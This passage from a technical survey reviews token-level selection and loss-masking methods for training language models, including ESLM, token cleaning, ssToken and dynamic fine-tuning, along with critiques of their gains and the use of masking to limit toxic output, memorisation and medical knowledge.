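A developer can avoid a reference model altogether by using the current model's own predictions. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM* (efficient selective language modeling), use one of two scores for each token. The first is the token loss. The second is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary before it sees the next token:

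H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is high when the model is undecided, so a confident mistake has high loss but low entropy.

ESLM first runs a batch through only the first few layers of the model, averages the token scores of each sequence, and drops the lowest-scoring sequences. It then runs the full model on the remaining sequences and masks the lowest-scoring tokens. A setting α fixes the share dropped in each step, and Bal and colleagues tried values between 5% and 20% in their main experiments. With loss as the score, the model trains on the average loss of its worst-predicted tokens, a quantity known in finance as conditional value at risk.

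Selecting examples with high loss failed on the mislabelled images that Mindermann and colleagues used. ESLM is less affected by noise because it removes only the easiest material, whereas the image experiment kept only the hardest tenth. Noise still seems to reduce the benefit. When Bal and colleagues replaced 5% of the target tokens with random ones, ESLM needed 5.4% less computation than ordinary training to reach a set validation loss. With 10% replaced, it needed 5.8% less. On clean text, the reduction for their smallest model was 16%.

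That model had 124 million parameters and trained on a corpus of six billion tokens. The first step, dropping sequences, saved 15% on its own, and masking tokens alone saved 2%, compared with 16% for the two together. Most of ESLM's benefit thus comes from pruning data during training.

The saving is also a theoretical count of arithmetic operations. Graphics processors are built for large, regular calculations, and selection breaks these up. In practice, ESLM took 9.9 to 11.7 hours to reach the target loss, compared with 5.3 hours for ordinary training. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks changed little. For the smallest model, it was 39.4 with the loss score, 39.0 with the entropy score and 38.5 with ordinary training. For a 774-million-parameter model trained on the same corpus, the averages were 43.6, 43.8 and 43.8 respectively.

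In sample passages, the loss score selected technical words such as "alkanes". The entropy score also selected many commas, full stops and words like "the" where the text could have continued in several ways.

### Token cleaning for fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning normally gives every response token the same weight. Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, treat this as a labelling error. They imagine that each token has a true label, 1 if it is worth training on and 0 if it isn't, and that ordinary fine-tuning labels every response token 1. Token cleaning estimates the true labels from the score

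score(xᵢ) = ℓ_base(xᵢ) − ℓ_ref(xᵢ)

where the base model is the model before fine-tuning, and the reference model is usually the same model after some fine-tuning on good examples. A token with a high score is one that good examples helped the model to predict. The method keeps the top 60% and masks the rest.

Token cleaning's score is close to Rho-1's excess loss, but the base model stays fixed, so one pass over the data is enough. It also ranks tokens across the whole dataset, so a poor example can lose all its tokens and a good one can keep nearly all of them. In a second version, called self-evolving cleaning, the reference model cleans one fifth of the data, trains on the result, and then cleans the next fifth.

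Pang and colleagues derive a condition for when cleaning should help. Let η be the share of wrong labels before cleaning and η̂ the share afterwards, M the number of tokens and r̂ the share kept. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, cleaning gives a lower upper bound on the error if

η − η̂ ≥ √(2 ln(4/δ)) · √(1/M) · (√(1/r̂) − 1)

The right-hand side is the loss from having fewer tokens. With ten million tokens, 60% kept and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.0003, so cleaning only has to correct about 3 labels in 10,000 to make up for the discarded tokens. At this size, the loss of data hardly matters, and the result depends on whether the scores identify the right tokens. The theory can't determine whether they do, because nobody knows the true labels.

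The researchers tested the method on 50,000 examples from five public instruction datasets, with a reference model fine-tuned on 10,000 of them. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta, the average score on seven tests was 49.9 with ordinary fine-tuning, 49.4 with a random 60% of tokens, 52.0 with fixed cleaning and 53.0 with self-evolving cleaning. Two thirds of self-evolving cleaning's 3.1-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning came from TyDiQA, which asks questions in several languages, and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. The score on school and university subjects fell from 57.3 to 56.2 over the rounds of self-evolving cleaning.

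A stronger reference model didn't reliably help. When Pang and colleagues used LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct as the reference, the trained model scored about 39 on TyDiQA, compared with 53 to 54 when they used the original reference model. The larger reference model itself scores only 21.6 on TyDiQA, and this weakness apparently affected which tokens it selected.

### ssToken: scores from the model's own past

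Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ssToken*, replace the reference model with an earlier copy of the model in training, usually the copy from before fine-tuning. Their first score is the retrospective excess loss:

REL(xᵢ) = ℓ_earlier(xᵢ) − ℓ_now(xᵢ) = ln( p_now(xᵢ) / p_earlier(xᵢ) )

The retrospective score is high for tokens that the model now predicts better than an earlier copy of itself did. If that copy stays fixed, a token's score rises as the model learns it, so the token tends to stay selected. With Rho-1, the score falls as the model learns the token, so training moves on to other tokens. A token that the model has not begun to learn gets a retrospective score near zero, as does a token of pure noise. At the start, the two copies are identical and every token scores zero, so Qin and colleagues describe early selection by this score as nearly random. They suggest updating the earlier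 copy gradually during long training runs.

The second score is meant to capture meaning, and it uses the model's attention mechanism. At each position, the attention weights over the text so far add up to one. The score is the total weight that a response token gives to the prompt, averaged over the H attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) in one of the later layers:

Attn(xᵢ) = (1/H) Σₕ Σⱼ A⁽ʰ⁾ᵢⱼ, with j running over the prompt

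The reasoning is that the prompt states the task, so a token that attends heavily to it is probably relevant. The measure is rough because it probably favours the beginning of a response. A token late in a long answer has more earlier answer text to attend to, which leaves less weight for the prompt.

The method rescales REL to between 0 and 1 within each response and averages it with the attention score. It then usually keeps the top 60% of tokens. In the researchers' experiments, either score alone beat ordinary fine-tuning, and the combination did better than either. The table gives average scores over ten tests for two LLaMA models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The Rho-1 column uses Rho-1's score within each example.

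| Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Rho-1 | Token cleaning | ssToken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 50.35 | 51.65 | 51.87 | 52.50 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 57.49 | 59.01 | 59.14 | 59.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.73 | 58.49 | 58.83 | 60.48 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 64.50 | 64.80 | 64.87 | 65.84 |

The reference-based methods helped both LLaMA models but lowered the smaller Qwen model's average score and barely changed the larger one's. ssToken raised the average for all four models, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. Much of the smallest model's gain again came from a single test. Its TyDiQA score rose by 11.6 points, while its scores on the other nine tests rose by about 1.1 on average.

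None of these methods shortens fine-tuning, because the model still has to process the masked tokens, but ssToken does not require training a reference model. Researchers are still looking for better token scores. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets*, for example, breaks a token's contribution to fine-tuning into separate parts to make the filtering easier to interpret.

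### Weighting tokens by their own probability

Dynamic fine-tuning, which *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduces, needs no second model and masks nothing. It multiplies each token loss by the probability p that the model currently gives to the correct token:

L = −sg(p) ln p

The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient", which means that training treats the weight as a fixed number and doesn't adjust it to lower the loss.

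The justification comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own responses and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Fine-tuning fits this description if the model earns a reward whenever its response matches the example. If the model produces a matching response with probability p, the reward has to be 1/p to reproduce the ordinary fine-tuning gradient. An example that the model would produce 1% of the time gets a reward of 100, while one that it would produce half the time gets 2. *On the Generalization of SFT* attributes unstable training and poor generalisation to this imbalance. Multiplying by p removes the imbalance by giving every matching response a reward of 1.

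Dynamic fine-tuning multiplies the gradient of ln p by p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. The gradient of ln p is the gradient of p divided by p, so this multiplication leaves the gradient of p itself. Dynamic fine-tuning therefore maximises the average probability of the correct token, while ordinary training maximises the average logarithm of that probability.

These aims lead to different models when a text has several reasonable continuations. In the earlier example, ordinary training fits the proportions in which "black", "green" and "nettle" follow "a cup of". Dynamic fine-tuning maximises 0.6 × p(black) + 0.3 × p(green) + 0.1 × p(nettle), which is highest when p(black) = 1. Real training stops well before this point, but it still pushes the model towards the most common continuation and away from matching how often the others occur. That may suit a mathematics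 problem with one right answer better than a question on which good sources differ.

### One sentence under several methods

Suppose the text about Canberra is now a training response to the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" The figures below are invented but plausible.

| Token | Probability now | Probability before fine-tuning | Reference model's probability | Attention to the prompt |
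|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| "Canberra" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "click" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| "here" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The next table gives the resulting scores. Its last column, p(1 − p), shows how strongly dynamic fine-tuning would push up the model's score for the token.

| Token | ESLM (loss) | Token cleaning | ssToken | Dynamic fine-tuning |
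|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| "Canberra" | 1.20 | 2.08 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| "click" | 3.91 | −3.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| "here" | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

ESLM ranks "click" first, because hardly anything in the sentence makes it predictable. Its entropy score would probably also put "click" first, since almost any word could follow a finished statement. At its usual settings, ESLM would keep "Canberra" as well and drop only very easy tokens such as "here". Token cleaning and ssToken both rank "Canberra" first, and if they kept half of the tokens, they would mask both words of the boilerplate. With equal weights, "click" would have the strongest push of the four, at 0.98, but dynamic fine-tuning reduces this to almost nothing. Perplexity pruning gives the whole passage a single score, about 3.8 with the probabilities in the first column, so it keeps or drops the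 fact and the boilerplate together, depending on how the rest of the corpus scores.

None of these scores depends on whether the statement is true. If the page named Sydney as the capital, a reference model that had learned the correct capital would give "Sydney" a low probability, and token cleaning would probably mask it. A reference model that had learned the same error might well select it.

### What the studies measured

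The pretraining studies tested capability. Marion and colleagues measured perplexity and fine-tuned some of their models on six language classification tasks. Ankner and colleagues used question-answering tasks. Bal and colleagues measured validation loss and performance on nine benchmarks of reading, common sense and general knowledge. They warn that a badly calibrated token filter might under-represent minority language, but they didn't test this.

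The closest any of them came to testing honesty was TruthfulQA, which both Pang and colleagues and Qin and colleagues used. LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 51.1 after fine-tuning with self-evolving cleaning, compared with 43.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. But for Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score from 56.3 to 50.5, and token cleaning lowered it further, to 46.1. With ssToken, the score was 50.8. TruthfulQA covers only part of honesty, since a model can avoid common misconceptions and still state its other errors with too much confidence.

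Neither of these fine-tuning studies checked whether the trained models refused harmful requests, or whether their written reasoning reflected how they reached an answer. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* scores tokens specifically for safety by comparing token losses with those of a model whose safety has already degraded.

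## Doubts about the gains from selection

Most tests of these selection methods come from the researchers who proposed them. Sceptics argue that such tests often put ordinary training at a disadvantage, that the effect of loss weights fades as training continues, and that masking a token saves almost no computation. The argument about fading effects is the weakest of the three for language models, although it has the most theoretical support.

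### Equal budgets and finished schedules

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Developers lower it gradually, and a model usually performs best only once the rate is close to zero. Comparing a finished run with an unfinished one can therefore overstate a speed-up. Suppose two runs of 100,000 steps start together, and the run with the new method finishes first because its steps are quicker. The ordinary run is then still partway through its schedule, and it performs worse than it would have on a shorter schedule ending at the same time.

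Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, found this flaw in several published comparisons and ran their own without it. They gave every method the same number of hours on a reference graphics processor and decayed its learning rate fully by the end. They trained BERT, a model that fills in hidden words from the text on both sides. Their version had 120 million parameters and trained mostly on web pages that it saw no more than once. They tested RHO-LOSS and selective backprop, which favours the examples with the highest loss. The hours counted for RHO-LOSS included scoring each batch with the main model, but not training and running its holdout model. GLUE and SuperGLUE in the table are sets of language-understanding tests.

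| Measure | Ordinary training | Selective backprop | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss, 24 hours | 2.10 | 2.18 | 2.16 |
| GLUE, 6 hours | 77.1 | 75.3 | 75.7 |
| GLUE, 24 hours | 78.3 | 77.9 | 77.8 |
| SuperGLUE, 24 hours | 58.6 | 58.5 | 58.7 |
| Validation loss, 12 hours, selection free | 2.21 | 2.23 | 2.19 |
| GLUE, 12 hours, selection free | 77.8 | 77.9 | 77.2 |

In the last two rows, the researchers ignored the computation needed for selection and gave every method as many training steps as the ordinary run, although this made RHO-LOSS take about 5.3 times as long. RHO-LOSS still improved validation loss by only 0.02 and did slightly worse on GLUE. On mislabelled clothing photographs, it had needed 18 times fewer steps than uniform sampling.

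The result is strong evidence against the idea that skipping noisy and familiar examples speeds up language modelling in general, but weaker evidence against Rho-1. Kaddour and colleagues selected whole sequences of 128 tokens, each of which probably mixes useful and useless material, and they trained their holdout model on ordinary text rather than curated text. An unfinished schedule is also unlikely to explain Rho-1's 16.5-point gain in mathematics, because both models in that comparison had processed the same 15 billion tokens.

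### Retests of token selection

Bal and colleagues compared ESLM with Rho-1. A 124-million-parameter model trained with Rho-1 on a fixed computing budget averaged 38.5 on nine benchmarks, the same as with ordinary training. Rho-1 took 17.9 hours to reach a validation loss that ordinary training reached in 5.3.

This was a hard test for Rho-1, because the reference model was an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same corpus, and Rho-1 had earlier gained much less in mathematics without a curated reference. Validation loss on the full corpus also penalises a method that neglects some tokens by design. The learning rate was set to decay over 200,000 steps, but the last checkpoint of the small ordinary model came at step 40,000, when the rate would still have been above 90% of its peak. We therefore can't tell how these methods would compare after a full schedule.

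Chai, Li and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable retest in *Unlocking Full Efficiency of Token Filtering in Large Language Model Training*. They trained TinyLlama on OpenWebMath with a reference model trained on curated text, and masked half of the tokens. The average over nine tests was 27.3, compared with 17.8 for ordinary training on the same corpus. The gain of 9.5 points is smaller than the one Lin and colleagues reported, but it comes from a different team and is far too large to dismiss as noise. The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the curated text, since ordinary training again made no use of it.

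*Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* compares fine-tuning on mathematical problems using Rho-1's rule, all tokens and random selection, averaging three runs of each. The general score covers science questions, common sense, academic subjects and programming.

| Base model | MATH, all tokens | MATH, random | MATH, Rho-1 | General, all tokens | General, random | General, Rho-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
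| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.7 | 11.3 | 14.7 | 40.8 | 45.3 | 44.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.9 | 18.0 | 23.0 | 44.5 | 45.8 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.4 | 45.8 | 47.3 | 60.3 | 58.9 | 59.6 |

Rho-1's rule beat random selection on MATH by 1.5 to 4.9 points, so its scores identify useful tokens. But it never clearly beat training on all tokens. Its advantage was that the two smaller models lost less of their general ability. Random selection preserved that ability just as well for Llama, which suggests that the benefit there came from training on fewer tokens, but the choice of tokens mattered for Gemma.

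Without a random control, redundancy in the data can be mistaken for a benefit of selection. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) illustrates this with selection of whole examples rather than tokens. Its fine-tuning set contained 62,562 examples of written reasoning. Training on all of them gave a mean score of 69.5, as did training on the best-structured quarter, but a random quarter gave 69.0. Before running this control, the researchers had predicted that selection would beat it by more than two points. In Pang and colleagues' work on token cleaning, however, selection did beat a random control, by at least 2.6 points.

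### Why weights can stop mattering

The theoretical objection applies to any weighted loss. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that when a network is large enough to fit every training example, the effect of the weights appears early in training and then fades.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that one measurement, x, separates photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The cat closest to the dogs is at x = 0, and the dog closest to the cats is at x = 10. The model learns a boundary b and a sharpness s, and gives the probability of "dog" as

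p(dog) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(x − b)))

The two closest photographs soon dominate the loss, which is approximately

L ≈ w_cat · exp(−s·b) + w_dog · exp(−s(10 − b))

For any given sharpness, the boundary that minimises this loss is

b = 5 + ln(w_cat / w_dog) / (2s)

If cats have 256 times the weight of dogs, the best boundary is at about 7.8 when s = 1, 5.3 when s = 10 and 5.03 when s = 100. Because the classes don't overlap, the model can always lower its loss by becoming more confident, so training keeps increasing s and the boundary moves towards 5, the midpoint between the closest cat and the closest dog, whatever the weights are.

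Mathematicians had proved results of this kind for linear networks. Byrd and Lipton tested ordinary nonlinear ones, including an image classifier trained on 5,000 photographs each of cats and dogs, with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of new photographs that a model labelled "dog" had no clear relation to its weights. The effect of the weights also faded when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, but with extreme weights the predictions took over 100 passes to settle, whereas developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four.

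Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect of weighting. In the example, a penalty that stopped s at 10 would leave the boundary at 5.3 instead of letting it return to 5. Removing some training examples also changed the final model, even though giving them a low weight did not.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the finding. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves that, with a squared loss, weighted and unweighted training of linear models and very wide networks reach the same solution if they start from the same point and continue long enough. A penalty on large parameters prevents this only if it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse. According to *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*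 (2021), earlier studies had shown that the effect of weighting fades only for losses with an exponential tail. The token loss has such a tail, so this restriction doesn't exclude language models.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain the early benefit of weighting in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and ten of each of two others. With ordinary training, the network began to tell the two rare digits apart only around step 183, while with weighted training it had improved on all four by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both methods reach the same end state, but weighting lets the network learn rare and common classes at similar speeds.

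### Language models rarely reach that stage

The cat and dog example relies on training the model until it fits everything, but pretraining usually stops long before that. A model sees most of its text once, or a few times at most, and *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) notes that standard language models gain little from more than a few repetitions. Pretraining therefore stays in the early phase, where even Byrd and Lipton found that weights have a large effect.

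Text is also unpredictable, unlike the labels on the cat and dog photographs. When several words can follow "a cup of", the loss has its minimum at finite parameters, and weights on the different words continue to affect the best fit. Unpredictability alone would not guarantee a lasting effect, because a large model can memorise noise. When Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of their photographs the wrong label, the network still fitted them all and the effect of the weights still faded. Long passages of text are nearly all unique, so a language model trained many times on a small collection could memorise each continuation in the same way.

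The objection should therefore be strongest for repeated fine-tuning on a small dataset, but weights can matter there too. *On the Way to LLM Personalization* (2024) trained a model to remember conversations with a user, normally making ten passes through each conversation's examples. Multiplying the loss on question and answer tokens by ten raised accuracy from 41.0% to 81.5% with a system prompt and from 17.0% to 75.0% without one, so the effect of the weights evidently had not faded after ten passes.

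In the formula for the boundary, the effect of any positive weight, however small, fades as s grows, but a photograph with a weight of exactly zero drops out of the loss altogether. If the closest dog, at 10, has zero weight and the next one is at 14, the boundary settles at 7. This matches Byrd and Lipton's finding that leaving examples out has a lasting effect. If a developer masks a token every time, the effect should likewise last however long training continues, although Rho-1's masks are less permanent.

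### The cost of a masked token

In *Flatter Tokens are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training*, Fan, Cao and colleagues (2026) wanted to shorten the training of a draft model, a small model that guesses several tokens ahead so that a larger one can generate text faster. They first tried masking tokens, but this did not meaningfully reduce training time.

Masking tokens in the loss saves almost no computation. The forward pass still has to process masked tokens because later tokens use them as context. The backward pass still covers them because later losses send gradients to their positions, and standard software processes every position in every layer. Fan and colleagues therefore dropped whole examples. Training on half of the data was more than twice as fast, and the final speed of text generation was within 4% of the speed reached with the full dataset.

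Chai and colleagues estimated that masking 40% of the tokens in a 22-layer model reduces training time by at most 1.2%. The software can skip that share of the backward pass only in the last layer, which saves about 1.8% of the whole backward pass, and the backward pass takes about two thirds of training time. Software for matrices that contain many zeros doesn't help, because it was ten times slower than ordinary software at 40% masking and becomes faster only when more than 95% of the tokens are masked.

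Centrifuge, a system originally called Collider, discards the gradients that would flow from later tokens to the masked positions, then packs the remaining gradients into smaller matrices that standard software handles efficiently. With half of the tokens masked, this reduced total training time by 18% to 35% on models with between 1.1 and 40 billion parameters, although the forward pass took as long as before.

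Centrifuge also stops later losses from training the model's representation of a masked token, although the model still reads that token as context. Accuracy in mathematics did not seem to suffer, but a developer who masks text to keep the model's understanding of it would lose part of that benefit.

### Speed per token, per unit of compute and per hour

The claim that selection speeds up learning is best supported when speed is measured in training tokens, and mainly for specialised training with a curated reference model. Lin et al. and Chai et al. both found large gains in mathematics from the same amount of text. For general text with an ordinary reference model, the gains were small or absent.

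Selection also requires computation to score the tokens. Suppose that it reaches a given accuracy after 3 billion tokens instead of 15 billion, a fivefold gain at the lower end of what Lin and colleagues reported. Scoring those tokens with a reference model of the same size adds up to a third more computation, equivalent to training on another 1 billion tokens. Their reference model had also trained three times on 0.5 billion tokens, which adds 1.5 billion. The total is equivalent to training on 5.5 billion tokens, still little more than a third of the computation ordinary training would take. A gain of only 10% or 20% per token would be too small to make up for this overhead.

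Scoring can cancel out a modest saving in training time. Chai and colleagues report that Centrifuge reduced the time per million tokens from 79.6 to 60.4 seconds for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Their figures don't include scoring by the reference model, which would take about as long as a forward pass, or 25 seconds. With scoring included, a single run would take about 85 seconds per million tokens, longer than ordinary training. By the same calculation, only one of their eight set-ups would still save time, about 5% for a model with 14 billion parameters. Developers who reuse stored scores over several runs would keep more of the saving.

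Selection looks worst when it is judged by measured hours. In the pretraining tests by Bal and colleagues, ordinary training reached the target loss sooner than every selection method. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* proposes a method for fine-tuning that shortened the final run from 2.29 to 2.14 hours of processor time, but preparing the selection took another 1.45 hours. A developer might still accept the extra hours for a better model, and some of the mathematical results would justify that. A developer who already has good curated text could also try adding it to the training data, which takes less computation than selection.

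## Masking unwanted text during pretraining

Selection methods choose tokens so that a model learns faster, and any effect on behaviour is a by-product. A developer can also set the weights to influence behaviour, for example by masking training text that is abusive, dangerous or private. This use of masking is the strongest argument that weights shape what a model will say and do.

Researchers have tried masking both to train models that recognise abuse without writing it and to keep models from learning how to make weapons. How well it serves each purpose depends on how much a model learns from text that it reads but never has to predict. Masking a passage is no better than deleting it if the model learns nothing from it. If the model learns a lot, masking could work for abuse but would be a poor way to keep the model ignorant about weapons.

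### Recognising toxic text without writing it

Wang and colleagues wanted the first kind of model. They call their method SLUNG (selective loss to understand but not generate). A classifier gives each token xᵢ a label lᵢ, which is 1 if the token is high-risk and 0 otherwise, and the loss on a document is

L = −Σ [ (1 − lᵢ) ln p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) + lᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

In the masked version, f is zero. In the unlikelihood version,

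f(xᵢ) = ln(1 − p(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

The unlikelihood loss on a token with probability p is −ln(1 − p). This is 0.105 when p is 0.1 and 2.303 when p is 0.9, the reverse of the ordinary loss. Its derivative with respect to the token's score is p. Training therefore strongly lowers the scores of high-risk tokens to which the model assigns a high probability, and barely changes the scores of those that are already unlikely.

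The test used OLMo 1B, an open model whose training text had passed through a toxicity filter. Wang and colleagues reran the last four billion tokens of its pretraining, replacing some documents with Reddit documents that had failed the filter. The added documents contained 212 million tokens, about 5% of the total. Much of this text was harmless, since an ordinary discussion can contain a single abusive sentence. The classifier rated 97 million tokens as not toxic, 81 million as possibly toxic and 34 million as definitely toxic.

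The table shows how each model treated the three groups, and its perplexity on new, non-toxic Reddit text.

| Model | Not toxic | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic | Reddit perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | Absent | Absent | Absent | 18.78 |
| Low-risk baseline | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent | 17.19 |
| Toxic baseline | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | 17.41 |
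| Masked | Ordinary loss | Masked | Masked | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Penalised | 17.91 |

The researchers measured the toxicity of each model's output by having it continue 2,000 prompts and scoring the continuations with an automatic rating service. They measured how well each model recognized toxicity by training a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

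The toxic baseline generated significantly more toxic text than any other model. The original OLMo generated the least but was the worst at recognizing it, and adding only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition. Both versions of SLUNG improved recognition and did better than the toxic baseline, which had trained on the same sentences in the ordinary way. The masked model differed from the low-risk baseline mainly in having the toxic sentences as context during training, so it must have learned something from text it was never trained to predict.

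A probe can show that the information is present in the model, but not that the model would use it to respond well to an abusive user. Masking also did not completely separate learning to read toxic text from learning to write it. In shorter runs with 20 to 320 million toxic tokens, masked models became somewhat more toxic as the amount grew, though far less so than models trained with the ordinary loss. Both versions kept their advantage after instruction tuning on 150,000 examples.

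Unlike masking, unlikelihood training made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text than the other models trained on Reddit. Penalising the "possibly toxic" sentences as well made it slightly worse still. When a classifier wrongly flags a harmless word, masking removes one training target, but the unlikelihood loss trains the model to avoid that word.

### Authors the model can describe but not name

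Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 1B on TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about invented authors, whom the model couldn't have known about beforehand. They trained it on the answers alone, with the authors' names masked or penalised. They then asked it the questions, and GPT-4o judged whether its replies were correct.

| Model | Replies containing a name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
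|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked names | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Penalised names | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The original model often repeats the name from the question. The model trained with names masked instead starts its replies with "She" or "He", or leaves out the subject, although nothing in the loss penalises a name. As with "nettle" in the earlier example, the probability goes to continuations that still count towards the loss. Masking did lose some knowledge, as the share of fully correct answers was about seven percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

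The questions contain the author's name, so the model has to recall the facts from the name. The masked name also came before the facts in training, and the model had to use it to predict them. The results are weaker evidence about the opposite direction, in which a user describes the author and asks for the name.

### Recitation and memorised secrets

Sometimes the unwanted output is a word-for-word copy of training text, such as a page of a copyrighted book. Masking every token of the book would lose most of its value as training data. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) introduces goldfish loss, which masks about one token in every k and averages the loss over the rest. The preceding tokens determine which tokens it masks, so a repeated passage has the same gaps each time. If the gaps were chosen at random for each repetition, the model would eventually train on every token in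 the passage.

A model that tries to recite the passage has to guess the missing tokens from its general knowledge of language. Suppose it gives each memorised token a probability of 0.999 and each masked one 0.95, and that every third token was masked. The probability of reproducing n tokens is

0.999^(2n/3) × 0.95^(n/3)

The probability of reproducing 16 tokens exactly is 75.3%, compared with 98.4% when the model has memorised all of them. For 256 tokens it is about 1%, compared with 77%. Small gaps therefore affect a page much more than a sentence.

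*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) retested goldfish loss on models with one, three and eight billion parameters, masking only 2% of tokens. The researchers gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage from a book and compared the next 500 tokens it generated with the original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. After 128 exposures, the eight-billion-parameter model with the ordinary loss scored above 0.95 on most passages. The models with goldfish loss stayed below 0.4, and their scores on other tasks were as good or better.

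Whether a model memorises a secret also depends on whether it can copy the secret from its input. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning experiments at OpenAI in which models were trained to rewrite emails, with the loss computed only on the rewritten version. Each of the planted test emails ended with a four-digit code, which the model had to include in its output. When the masked input contained the code, the model learned to copy it and, even after extensive repetition, could not recall it once the researchers removed it from the input. When the input omitted the code, the model had to associate it with the sender, and recall could become reliable. Masked text thus affects what the model stores only to the extent that storing something helps it predict the tokens included in the loss.

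In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on medical records in which patients' names appeared only in the input and were irrelevant to the task. They then prompted each model with text from the records and counted how often it continued with any name in the dataset. For Llama 3.2 3B, the count rose from 945 before fine-tuning to 4,803 afterwards, but for Gemma 3 4B it fell from 1,234 to 499. These results are relevant to masking only if the loss excluded the inputs, as it usually does in fine-tuning. If it did, they are a reason for caution, because some models learned names from text excluded from the loss.

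### When the masked text is wrong

*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* provides the most direct test of what models learn from masked text. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced about 10% of the tokens in a training corpus with wrong ones and recorded their positions. They could then use a wrong token only as a target, only as context for later tokens, or as both, and measure how much worse the model became at predicting clean text.

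Some replacements were random, and others were plausible words from a small language model. Plausible replacements did less damage than random ones when the model was trained to predict them, but more when they served as context. A model can easily learn to ignore a random string in the middle of a sentence, but a plausible wrong word leads it to predict the wrong continuation. This pattern held for three model families.

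Yuan and colleagues then masked the loss on every plausible wrong token, since they knew exactly where these tokens were. Masking recovered none of the damage. It increased the damage by 13% for GPT-2-large, an older model trained on nine billion tokens, and made almost no difference for a newer small model. When they instead kept every loss and added an input signal marking the same tokens as unreliable, both models recovered about 40% of the damage. Masking also left the models with a tenth fewer targets to learn from, which may explain why GPT-2 did worse, but removing the main source of harm should have made up for that.

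So a model does learn from masked text, and it also learns to rely on the errors in it. This is less worrying for toxic text than for false text, because the damage came from words that did not fit what followed them, and an insult usually fits the reply. Wang and colleagues found no loss of general prediction from their toxic documents. But a developer who masks misinformation may still train the model to treat it as sound context.

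### Medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Rathi and Radford had the opposite aim to Wang and colleagues. They wanted a model that lacks a dangerous capability altogether. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show real dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They counted as medicine what is useful in a clinic, such as symptoms, treatments, drugs and the workings of disease, but not psychiatry or public health.

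The training corpus was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. To find the medical tokens in it, they worked in three steps.

1. They took a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Claude models described each feature and judged whether it was medical, which left 600 features.
2. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, or if one was active and a neighbouring token already had the label. The second rule catches the whole of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
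3. They used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a much cheaper classifier for the whole corpus. It draws on two small language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, because only the context shows whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program.

On a test set, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.894. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged tokens that were medical and the share of medical tokens that the classifier flagged.

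The token labels show that dropping whole documents is imprecise. About 77% of documents contained some medical tokens. A separate classifier for whole documents flagged 18% as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both filters on models with 521 million parameters. For the same drop in medical performance, filtering tokens always harmed biology performance less than filtering documents did.

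### What removal took away

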